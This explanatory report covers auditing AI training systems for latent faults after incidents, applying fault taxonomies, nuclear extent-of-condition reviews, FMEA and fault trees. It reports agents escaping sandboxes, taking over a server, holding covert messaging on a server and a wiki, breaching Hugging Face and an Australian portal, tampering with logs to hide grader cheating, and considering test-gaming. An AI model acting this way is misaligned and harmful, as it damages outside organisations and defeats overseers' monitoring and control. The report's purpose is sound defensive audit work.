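# Auditing AI training infrastructure for hidden faults after a serious incident

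## Faults, failures and the parts of a training system

An audit of AI training infrastructure after a serious incident is a search for defects that the incident did not reveal. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, using software, practice tasks and safeguards that many teams and suppliers have built. Sometimes an event in that system is serious enough to stop work, make the developer notify outsiders or trigger a legal duty to report. Engineers then look for the cause and repair it, but the system may still contain other defects, perhaps of a quite different kind, that have done no visible harm so far.

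OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training after security incidents twice in 2026 and used both pauses to look for further weaknesses. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after models in one of its security tests escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It paused again in September because a research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and resumed on October 1.

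### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard reference for the terms computer engineers use to describe defects and their consequences. In its scheme, a system delivers a service to its users, who may be people or other machines. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The wording is deliberately cautious because someone has to decide what counts as the cause.

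A fault can sit in a system for years without producing an error. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it, and they reserve the word "latent" for errors that are present but undetected. An error doesn't always become a failure, because the program may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it. The term *latent fault* is slightly broader than "dormant fault" or "latent error". It means a defect that has not yet produced a visible failure, whether because the fault is dormant or because nobody has noticed its errors.

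A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The training program runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss (the gradient), changes the weights accordingly and repeats the process. Most of this is multiplication and addition, and the chips that do it, such as GPUs, are called accelerators.

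Suppose one circuit in one accelerator multiplies wrongly when the chip is hot. The fault is dormant while the chip stays cool. When the chip heats up, the circuit returns a wrong product without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong product is an error in the state of the training run. It passes into a gradient and then into the weights, where later steps may or may not cancel its effect. If the finished model answers questions wrongly as a result, the error has become a failure.

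In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined how defective hardware affects training. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on these and on healthy machines, in a set-up where any difference had to come from the hardware. In one experiment they gave an existing model further training on CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The model from the healthy machine answered 90.8 percent of the test questions correctly, and most of the defective machines produced models within about a point of that. On one defective machine, the loss jumped shortly before training ended, and the finished model got every question wrong. Yet when the same machine trained the model on a different question set, OpenbookQA, the result scored 84.7 percent, slightly better than the healthy machine's 83.8.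 The two runs on the defective machine differed in the training task and in when the errors occurred.

The chain also repeats from one level to the next. A wrong product is a failure of the chip and a fault in the training run that depends on the chip. So "what failed?" has several correct answers, depending on where one draws the system's boundary.

### The people behind the faults

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, drew a related distinction between two kinds of human failure in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by front-line staff that do harm at once. Latent failures are earlier decisions, typically by designers, managers or maintenance staff, whose damage shows only when they combine with a local trigger. If an engineer starts a training run with the wrong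 settings file, that is an active failure, while a manager's decision two years earlier that nobody needs to check settings files is a latent one.

Reason's latent failures are decisions, whereas a latent fault in a training system is usually the result of such a decision. Both can exist long before the accident. To show how much earlier decisions matter, he used an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 significant events reported at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts had identified 387 root causes. People had produced at least 92 percent of them, but operators had initiated only about 8 percent. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by management. The proportions may differ in a data centre, but the general pattern probably holds, since a training run mostly carries out choices that people made before it started.

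### The layers of a training system

The bottom layer consists of the accelerators, the network that carries partial results between them, and the storage that keeps the training data and periodic copies of the weights. Ma and colleagues note that Meta used about 16,000 GPUs to train one version of its Llama 3 model. Latent faults in this layer could include the overheating multiplier and a damaged copy of the weights that nobody opens until a run has to restart from it. Testing the machines on arrival is not enough, because some of the defective machines in the experiment passed their initial checks and began to fail only after use in training.

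The next layer consists of the training code and the compiler, which translates that code into instructions for the chips. Avižienis and colleagues point out that faulty tools introduce faults into whatever people build with them. A compiler might generate wrong instructions for one unusual size of matrix. Every run that used a matrix of that size would then contain errors, even on healthy chips, so replacing the chips would not fix the problem.

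Settings and third-party packages sit above the code. A setting can open a network connection that should have stayed closed, and this may go unnoticed until something uses the connection. Packages are software from outside, and a developer who installs one also installs its defects. While testing its defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on affected machines. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time, so people using the released version still had the flaw months later.

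Tasks and graders are a layer that ordinary computing systems lack. They matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. A grader, which is a program or another model, scores the full record of each attempt, known as a rollout. The training code then changes the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, whether or not the developer wanted that behaviour.

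A latent fault in this layer can be mundane. In May 2026 OpenAI asked a model to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, but the model's environment had no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not meant to set an impossible task. A grader can also be too easy to satisfy. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI researchers, describes a model that had to repair a small program and noticed that the tests checked only one function. It considered making that function always report success, which would pass the tests without the repair. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, meaning that the system does what its written description requires but the description is wrong.

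The last layer is safeguards. A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run programs without reaching the developer's other systems or the internet. Monitors are programs that check a model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and raise an alert when something looks wrong. A shutdown control halts the work. At OpenAI, the work is halted if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

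Safeguards are hard to inspect because a broken one can look the same as a working one until something happens. People will notice a detector that raises false alarms, but perhaps not one that misses real events. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, found a real case of a silent fault in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. It could have hidden hundreds of a model's actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times. A shutdown command that lacks the permissions to stop one type of job would be a similar latent fault, unnoticed until someone needed to stop such a job.

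### Hardware, software and safety faults

Faults can be sorted into three kinds. Hardware faults are physical defects in chips, cables or disks. Software faults are defects in code, settings or packages. Safety faults are defects that lead training to produce a model with dangerous behaviour, or that weaken the means of monitoring and stopping such a model.

A safety fault can also be a hardware or software fault, because hardware and software are places where a defect can be, while safety describes what the defect endangers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes one such case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A technical error had exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought of its model Claude Mythos to the reward function, the part of training that assigns scores. A chain of thought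 is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If training also scores this text, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and the text becomes weaker evidence of what the model is going to do.

An ordinary technical mistake caused the incident. It may have damaged oversight, and it went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A training run with this kind of fault can finish on schedule and produce a capable model despite rewarding the wrong behaviour throughout. A team that looked only for crashes and wrong arithmetic would have no reason to investigate such a run.

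### What sets a post-incident audit apart

Several other activities are also called "audits", "reviews" or "investigations". A root-cause investigation starts from a known event and works backwards. OpenAI's investigation, according to its technical report, aimed to reconstruct what the models had done, understand why the safeguards had failed and prevent a recurrence. Even an excellent investigation of this kind can miss faults that played no part in the event. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* argues that the findings also depend on the investigators' assumptions about how accidents happen. For example, investigators who assume that an accident has a single chain of causes will tend to look for one and overlook other contributing factors.

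Routine monitoring runs continuously but covers only signals chosen in advance. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, one defective machine repeatedly corrupted calculations while its loss curve remained identical to a healthy machine's, so watching the curve would not have revealed the fault.

A compliance audit compares a developer's practice with a written standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, refers to the EU AI Act and to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Checking each requirement is useful, but a company can meet all of them while a grader rewards the wrong behavior.

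A post-incident audit treats the incident as a warning and examines the system as it stands now, including the parts that worked during the incident. OpenAI's search during its September pause was partly of this kind. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and wrongly configured services, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company repaired these before training resumed. Because the search was for ways out of containment, it would have found a defective multiplier or a badly written task only by luck.

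### Searching for something unknown

The auditor doesn't know what form the remaining faults take. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had produced new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. The company sensibly paused access and built new tests from what it had seen, but it could do this only after the failures had occurred.

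Even a fault of a familiar kind may be hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it, and they judge that most of the development faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. A test may find nothing because there is no fault, or because the conditions were wrong, such as a chip being too cool to trigger it.

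Reason saw a version of this problem in his own theory, conceding in 1990 that the idea of latent failures would be of little use if investigators could identify them only after a particular accident. Ten years later, in *Human error* (2000), he asserted that people can find and remedy latent conditions, his later term, before any harm occurs, though he gave no figures for how often they do. The Brotli flaw slightly supports his claim, because OpenAI found it through a deliberate search. It is much weaker evidence of how many similar flaws the search missed. A developer cannot tell from a list of twenty repaired faults whether the system contained twenty-one or two hundred.

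## How far the search must reach beyond the known cause

The fault behind an incident gives an auditor somewhere to start. The same fault may exist elsewhere, and its underlying cause may have produced other faults. Nuclear regulators use the term *extent of condition* for the first possibility and *extent of cause* for the second.

### Two search lists for one fault

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plants after problems near the mild end of its scale under procedure 95001, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026). It expects the plant's own investigation to include two reviews. The extent-of-condition review assesses how far "the actual condition", such as a failed valve or an inadequate procedure, may exist elsewhere in the plant. The extent-of-cause review assesses whether the root causes also apply to other departments,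 activities or types of equipment.

The procedure's example concerns the safety injection system, which pumps emergency cooling water into a reactor. Suppose workers have left one of its valves in the wrong position. An extent-of-condition search would check the positions of other valves. In the example, though, the fire protection staff noticed that their fire suppression systems relied on the same method of tagging and aligning equipment, so the same root causes could affect them. The plant changed the control procedure for fire suppression and trained all the fire protection staff, without needing to find a misaligned fire valve first.

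Under procedure 95001, inspectors challenge the plant's analysis but don't have to repeat it. For more serious problems, the NRC's procedure 95002, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), requires them to independently assess the extent of condition and the extent of cause.

A fault that OpenAI (2026) described on its status page shows how the two lists diverge in software. In November 2025 the company split one large service into several smaller ones. One of the new services lacked the correct value for a variable it needed to publish audit logs, the records that let customers check activity on their accounts. The service dropped those records until customers complained in February 2026. OpenAI's alerts didn't catch the problem because a second, unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring.

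The extent-of-condition list here contains only the other services that came out of the split, and an engineer could check the variable in all of them in an afternoon. The extent-of-cause list depends on why the value was wrong. If engineers copied settings by hand, any setting they copied that way, in any service, might be wrong, including permissions and time limits. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. If that counts as a cause, the list includes every log in the company that could stop without anyone noticing, even in services that were not part of the split.

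How far the search reaches depends largely on how the investigators word the condition and the cause. Paradies (2022), in *Extent of Cause … Extent of Condition*, blames much of the misuse of both terms on misunderstandings of the word "similar". A narrow wording produces a short list that is quick to check, which is perhaps why the NRC puts a narrowly defined scope first among the common problems of root-cause analysis. A wording can also be too broad to use, as with "engineers make mistakes", which would put every setting in the company on the list. To avoid this, investigators can use the NRC's criteria for a root cause, which are that correcting it should prevent similar conditions and that the plant should realistically be able to correct it. A company can stop engineers from copying settings by hand, but not from making mistakes.

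### From the first warnings to the breach

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI had found and repaired one fault before the breach. The incident involved agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. OpenAI kept these agents in sandboxes, where an internal server supplied the software packages they needed.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent in a training run left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By May 26, some agents had also gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team noticed both problems around that time.

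A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skill and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on July 4, the volume of agent activity brought the server down. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

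Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the server. (Its report dates the rebuilt server to July 6, but the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists it under July 8.) On July 6, OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on July 20 it found evidence that its agents were probably the intruder.

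### Which search would have been wide enough on July 6

Described most narrowly, the condition on July 6 was the flaw that had given agents administrator control. An extent-of-condition search based on that description would have covered other copies of the server software with the same flaw. That search was worth doing, but it would have missed the flaw that agents used two days later.

OpenAI could also have defined the condition as any security flaw in the package server and reviewed the whole program. That review might have found the second flaw, but was unlikely to do so within a day. Finding it would not have made the server safe, because agents exploited another unknown flaw in the same software on July 9.

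A better description of the problem was that supposedly isolated agents could reach a service with its own connection to the internet. OpenAI could have acted on this without finding the particular flaw that agents would use next. A list of such services would have included the package server and a second service that gave some tasks controlled access to web pages. Agents had already misused the second service in May. OpenAI could then have cut those connections until it had checked them. It did roughly this on July 20, when it initially denied these workloads all outbound network access, and it later removed the package server from the environment. Cutting the connections on July 6 would have stopped useful work, since some tasks need to install software. Still, this seems to be the narrowest description that would have prevented the breach if OpenAI had acted on it.

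Tracing the extent of cause means searching in different places. A team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, yet the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or what it implied. One cause was that reports of strange agent behaviour stayed with the people who had made them. The NRC procedure requires an explanation of why a plant did not catch a problem earlier, when it was milder. Its examples include failing to recognise a problem's importance and failing to raise a concern with management. Under the procedure, such failures may be signs of a more substantial problem.

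An extent-of-cause search on July 6 could have begun by asking every research team what else they had seen agents do. This would probably have revealed a second case. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that agents first wrote to a German wiki on May 24 and used its pages to exchange information. Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses browsed the site on June 21 as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. OpenAI later explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, largely as a research question. Fortune (2026) notes that the company's statement did not say when it had learned of the wiki activity, but the June visits suggest that someone there knew two weeks before July 6.

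Some of this may be hindsight, because on July 6 nobody at OpenAI knew about the second flaw or that agents would go on to attack another company. A fair judgement of the on-call staff would also need to consider the similar alerts that came to nothing. But the company already knew that agents in one of its tests had seized control of an internal server. Its event table also lists three failed attempts on July 6, presumably by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. These attempts were a sign that the behaviour had continued after the repair.

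OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Identifying the second flaw takes hindsight, but much less is needed to see that the company was about to restart the same tests with the same kind of agents next to the same server.

A wide search takes time, and its scope may change along the way. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, notes that the need for an extent-of-condition evaluation sometimes becomes clear only after corrective action has begun. Even listing the affected workloads can take longer than expected. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads using the family of models behind the incident were shut down, but on July 29 the company found one more copy running. A developer can deal with this by imposing a wide restriction at once and lifting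 it piece by piece as the search clears each part of the system.

### Searching old records

The other half of an extent-of-condition search is a *lookback review*, a search of stored records for earlier events like the one that caused the incident. For AI agents, the central record is the rollout, which includes the model's chain of thought and the commands it gave to its tools. Network logs, security alerts and the contents of shared servers help investigators check what those commands actually did.

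After the July incident, OpenAI analysed millions of rollouts from past training runs and tests, and its review has since grown to about 50 petabytes of records, more than people could read. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes a two-stage process in which AI systems pick out potential cases and human investigators then examine the evidence. The work uses roughly 7,000 accelerators and costs more than $500,000 a day. Sada Elbalad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, an Arabic report that draws on the Guardian, adds that the company is searching its logs month by month for cases where models accessed or changed websites, or handled passwords and other credentials.

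The main measure of such a filter is its recall, the share of relevant events that it finds. Suppose a developer has 10 million rollouts, and agents exchanged forbidden messages in 1,000 of them. A filter with a recall of 50 percent finds 500. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other rollouts, investigators receive about 10,500 cases, of which only one in 21 is real. They could make the filter more sensitive to catch more of the real cases, but if it then wrongly flagged one in a hundred, they would have about 100,000 false alarms to read.

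Knowing the pattern can help investigators find more cases without raising more false alarms. In May, a note asking whether anyone had a missing file would have looked harmless to most reviewers. Once investigators know that such notes grew into a message board, they can describe them to the filter and test it on confirmed examples. In the same illustration, recall might rise to 90 percent with no increase in false alarms. OpenAI says that it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall in this way. The improved search of stored rollouts showed that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. These were earlier signs of the behaviour seen in July.

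However, OpenAI claims this improvement only for the types of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A filter tuned to find messages between agents may be no better than before at finding, say, a model that deliberately does poor work.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test with the same limitation. OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test shows that OpenAI repaired a known gap, but it is weaker evidence about the next incident because OpenAI had already studied the July incident. A containment failure in September is better evidence because it was new, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes.

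### Records that are missing or altered

A lookback review can find only what the records contain. METR and Redwood Research ran into this problem when they studied the agents' behaviour in the July incident. The reviewers noted gaps in their first set of transcripts, so they returned to OpenAI in mid-August to work with a more comprehensive set (METR, 2026).

An AI agent under investigation may also try to change the evidence. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that graders and monitors see. But a completely successful attempt would leave nothing to observe, so reviewing the logs cannot by itself establish that they are intact.

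The usual protection is storage that the agent cannot alter. A separate system receives each entry as it occurs and allows additions but no changes or deletions. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The keys to this storage must be kept where the agents cannot reach them, even if they take over the server they are using. On July 5 the agents had taken over their server, and the rebuild then wiped the message board. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage before the rebuild, so investigators still had a copy to examine.

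Tamper-proof storage cannot protect records that never reach it. In the audit-log fault of November 2025, which concerned customers' accounts rather than training, the service failed to send records to the log, so no later search could recover them from it. Before trusting a search that found nothing, an auditor should therefore compare the number of records with the amount of work the system did.

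### What the reviews found

Within weeks, investigators had found further incidents at OpenAI and were examining log data from earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) in early August. Reuters could not establish how many incidents there were or when they happened. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents.

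The number of notices is not a count of break-ins or faults. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the owner meant the information to be public. One badly restricted training run could also lead to dozens of notices. The company has found no other compromise as large or as severe as the one at Hugging Face, but the review is continuing and it expects to notify more organisations.

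In June an agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The authorities did not hear of it until September. According to Sada Elbalad, OpenAI did not discover until late September that agents had also obtained non-public data on past bushfires from a government website in New South Wales. It told the state government after a 48-hour review.

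The Medicare case happened before July 6, so the problem OpenAI was repairing that day, agents getting into places they should not be, already extended well beyond one server. No lookback review could have found this in the single day before testing resumed. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI expects the full review to take months. The time a review takes is the strongest reason for restricting first and searching afterwards.

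Anthropic reviewed its own past tests the same summer. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September it disclosed a fourth incident (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). If the fourth breach took place before the July disclosure, Anthropic missed it in the first review and found at most three in four serious breaches. If it took place afterwards, the repairs were too narrow.

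### Whether the search stops at the company's border

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are similar enough to raise the question of whether a fault at one company should prompt a search at another. Models from Google and Meta also caused incidents in tests run by the contractor Irregular. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports that in the Google case, a Gemini model got out of its test environment and accessed real systems.

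When a contractor's test environment has a fault, the developer's own extent-of-condition search may find nothing, because the faulty settings are on the contractor's machines. The contractor has the more useful list, of every environment it built the same way for any client. The extent of condition therefore crosses company borders, and a developer that learns of an incident at a competitor should at least ask whether the two share a supplier.

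The extent of cause is less obvious. Under the NRC procedure, a lightning strike can be one of the causes of a problem but not the root cause, because the plant cannot prevent the next one. The plant's failure to plan for lightning can be a root cause. Similarly, a contractor's mistake may be outside the developer's control, but a developer that hands over a capable model without checking that the test environment is really isolated has a fault of its own. The search would then cover every outside party that runs the developer's models, whether or not that party has ever worked with Irregular.

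OpenAI has taken a step in this direction. In a post about incidents during outside evaluations of its models, it reports that a misconfigured test environment had given models access to the public internet. It connects these events with the Hugging Face incident and argues that the environments where developers build models and those where outside partners test them both need to improve.

Nuclear plants have a regular channel for learning about faults found elsewhere. In its procedure, the NRC expects a plant's investigators to consider external databases of operating experience, such as the commission's own notices and letters to plants and warnings from equipment vendors. Software has a partial equivalent. When OpenAI told JFrog about the server flaw on July 6, the vendor got the chance to fix the product for every other customer. But there is often no vendor to notify about a badly isolated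 test environment or a habit that models have picked up in training. Fortune reports that after the wiki case became public, OpenAI argued that the AI industry lacks a standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behavior. Without one, a developer may first learn from the news that a competitor has had the same fault.

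## Failure-mode analysis and fault trees

A search that starts from an incident covers the known fault and related ones. To find latent faults unrelated to the incident, an auditor needs a different starting point. The auditor can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work up from each component to the effects of its failure, or build a fault tree to work down from a failure they want to avoid to its possible causes.

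### From each component to its effects

The classic instructions for FMEA are the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The standard ceased to be official in 1998, but its eight steps still describe the method well:

1. Define the system, the purpose of each part and what counts as a failure.
2. Draw diagrams of how the parts depend on each other.
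3. List the ways each part, and each connection between parts, can fail, along with the effects.
4. Rate each failure by its worst possible consequence.
5. Note how anyone would detect the failure and what would limit the damage.
6. Propose a change that would remove the failure or control the risk.
7. Work out what else that change would affect.
8. Write up the analysis, including the problems that no change of design could fix.

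A failure mode is the way a part fails, as distinct from the failure's cause and effect. The standard lists prompts to help analysts think of failure modes. A part might start too early, fail to start, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or produce degraded output.

The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses two amplifiers that back each other up to show why it matters how a component fails. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the system stopped only when both failed, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing it would be one in a million. But an amplifier that short-circuits takes down the whole system, even if the other is working. In the example, short circuits make up 5 percent of failures, and the analysts cautiously treat another 5 percent, of various kinds, as equally serious. The chance of losing the system is then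 1 in 5,000, or 200 times the original estimate.

The 1980 standard excludes software. The International Electrotechnical Commission says the current international standard, its *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), applies to hardware, software, human actions and the interfaces between them, so it could cover every layer of a training system.

The table below covers four components. Its severity categories come from the Department of Defense standard, which runs from I (catastrophic) to IV (minor) and lets analysts adapt the definitions where the military ones don't fit. Here, category I means people lose control of a model or it does serious harm outside the company. Category II means training produces a model unfit for use.

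| Component | How it fails | Possible cause | Immediate effect | Worst effect | How anyone would notice | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Returns a wrong product when hot, with no error signal | Manufacturing defect or wear | One gradient is wrong | The finished model is unfit for use | A program repeats some calculations and compares the results | II |
| Compiler | Generates wrong instructions for one size of matrix | A case that nobody tested | Every accelerator makes the same mistake | The finished model is unfit for use | Engineers compare results with those from a different compiler | II |
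| Grader | Gives full marks to a rollout that hasn't done the task | The test checks only one function | Training rewards the wrong behaviour | The model learns to satisfy tests by any means, and does so where the stakes are high | People read a sample of high-scoring rollouts | I |
| Shutdown control | Fails to stop one type of job | A missing permission | The job keeps running after the command | A model that has escaped its sandbox carries on | Nobody would notice in normal use | I |

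The detection column is the most useful one for an auditor looking for latent faults. Repeating a calculation on another accelerator could expose the defective chip, but not the compiler fault, because both chips would follow the same wrong instructions. The fault in the last row cannot be detected during normal work, so finding it requires a proof test, a deliberate test of a safeguard that normally stands idle. An auditor could reasonably sort the worksheet by the detection column and begin with the rows where it is empty.

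The grader row in the table depends on how the team describes the grader's job in step 1. A team that copies its description from the code will write "runs the tests and reports the result", and will miss the fault because the grader does exactly that. The fault shows up only if the team describes the job as "rewards rollouts that repair the program".

Vesely and colleagues warn that the exercise is futile if it becomes form-filling. They also think it foolhardy for one analyst to analyze a complex system alone. In a training system, the person who knows how the chips fail probably knows little about the graders.

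### Multiplying ranks

Even a modest worksheet may contain more rows than a team can deal with at once. A common way to order them is the *risk priority number*:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The team ranks each factor, usually from 1 to 10, and a higher rank is always worse. A 10 for detection means that nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. With invented ranks, the four rows come out like this:

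| Component | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 9 | 7 | 6 | 378 |
| Accelerator | 7 | 7 | 6 | 294 |
| Shutdown control | 10 | 3 | 9 | 270 |
| Compiler | 7 | 3 | 7 | 147 |

The standard objection is that the formula multiplies these ranks as if they were quantities. Ranks only give an order, so a failure with an occurrence of 7 happens more often than one with a 3, but not necessarily seven-thirds as often. If 7 stands for once a month and 3 for once in ten years, the first failure is 120 times as frequent.

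The objection matters in practice because the choice of severity numbers can change which repair comes first. Suppose another team writes 20 instead of 10 for the worst severity and leaves the other ranks alone. Both scales put the four failures in the same order of severity, so neither is more correct. But the shutdown control's score rises from 270 to 540, which moves it from third place to first.

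The risk priority number has some value as a rough sort, because calculating it requires a team to discuss and record three judgements about each failure. Two simple alternatives avoid the multiplication. Under the Department of Defense standard, analysts give first priority to eliminating category I and II failures, however rare they are. Analysts can also place each failure in a grid of severity against likelihood. The IEC added a method based on such a grid in its 2018 edition, along with other ways of calculating the risk priority number. For a post-incident audit, severity should probably come first, because people know much more about the consequences of a failed shutdown control than about how often one fails.

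### Two failures at once

The more serious weakness of FMEA is that analysts consider only one failure at a time, and no scoring system can fix this. Under the Department of Defense standard, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system.

Suppose the worksheet has a fifth row for the online check, the program that repeats some calculations while training runs. If the check stops working while every accelerator is healthy, the model is unharmed. If an accelerator miscalculates while the check is working, the check catches the error. Each row therefore looks tolerable on its own, but if both failures happen together, a wrong update enters the model and stays there.

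OpenAI's loss of customers' audit logs went unnoticed for months because two faults combined, one in the service and one in its monitoring.

The standard makes an exception for failures that nobody can detect, for which the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do. This would cover the broken check if the analyst realises that its failure is undetectable. The standard also calls for identifying multiple failures with catastrophic or critical results, but a worksheet with one row per failure is a poor tool for finding them.

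Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. A worksheet with 200 failure modes has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Vesely and colleagues tabulate all the pairs for a fuel system with four valves, each of which can stick open or closed, but consider the technique feasible only for relatively simple systems.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation of the probability of a successful mission gave an unacceptably low figure. The result discouraged the agency from making more such calculations, and it relied on FMEA and other non-numerical methods instead. It recognised the importance of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

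### Working backwards from one failure

In a fault tree, the analyst chooses one failure, the *top event*, and looks only for combinations of faults that could cause it, which avoids listing every combination. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing the top event carefully, because one that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view. For example, "training goes wrong" would be too general, and "accelerator 4,112 multiplies wrongly" too specific.

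A system may need only a few trees. For the Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts drew three, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a launch caused by a fault. They found that tracing the causes of these three events covered the whole system. A training system might similarly start with three top events: a wrong update stays in the model, training rewards behaviour nobody wanted, and a model escapes its restrictions and nobody stops it.

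The analyst writes the immediate causes of the top event below it and joins them with a gate. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The analyst then breaks down each cause the same way, until the remaining events are simple enough to estimate or not worth dividing further.

A finished tree may contain the same event in several places, so its drawing can be misleading about what matters. Engineers therefore reduce it to its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. They write the tree as algebra, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. One example in the handbook comes to

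T = (A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

where T is the top event. Multiplying out gives A·C, B·C, C, A·B and A·B·C. But C is enough by itself, so every other combination that contains C is redundant, and so

T = C + A·B

The tree has two minimal cut sets, C alone and the pair A·B. The handbook applies this result to a reactor that gets its water from two pumps through one valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed (C) or both pumps fail (A and B). A reader could see this from a diagram of the pipes, but few people could do so for a system with thousands of parts.

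An auditor can work through the cut sets in order of size, starting with single events that cause the failure by themselves, then pairs, then larger groups, because larger groups are usually much less likely. If the developer has a rule that no single fault may put a wrong update into the model, the auditor can check whether the rule holds by looking for cut sets with one member.

The analyst has to go down the tree in small steps. Vesely and colleagues often gave students an exercise about a tank that bursts if its pump runs too long. The most common mistake was to jump straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch that should have stopped the pump. This missed a relay between the two, whose failure accounted for about 86 percent of the total probability of a burst in the worked solution. In AI training, the immediate cause of a wrong update is that the training program applied a wrong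 gradient. An analyst tempted to jump straight to "bad chip" could overlook that the network may have damaged the gradient on the way or that the program may have read the wrong data.

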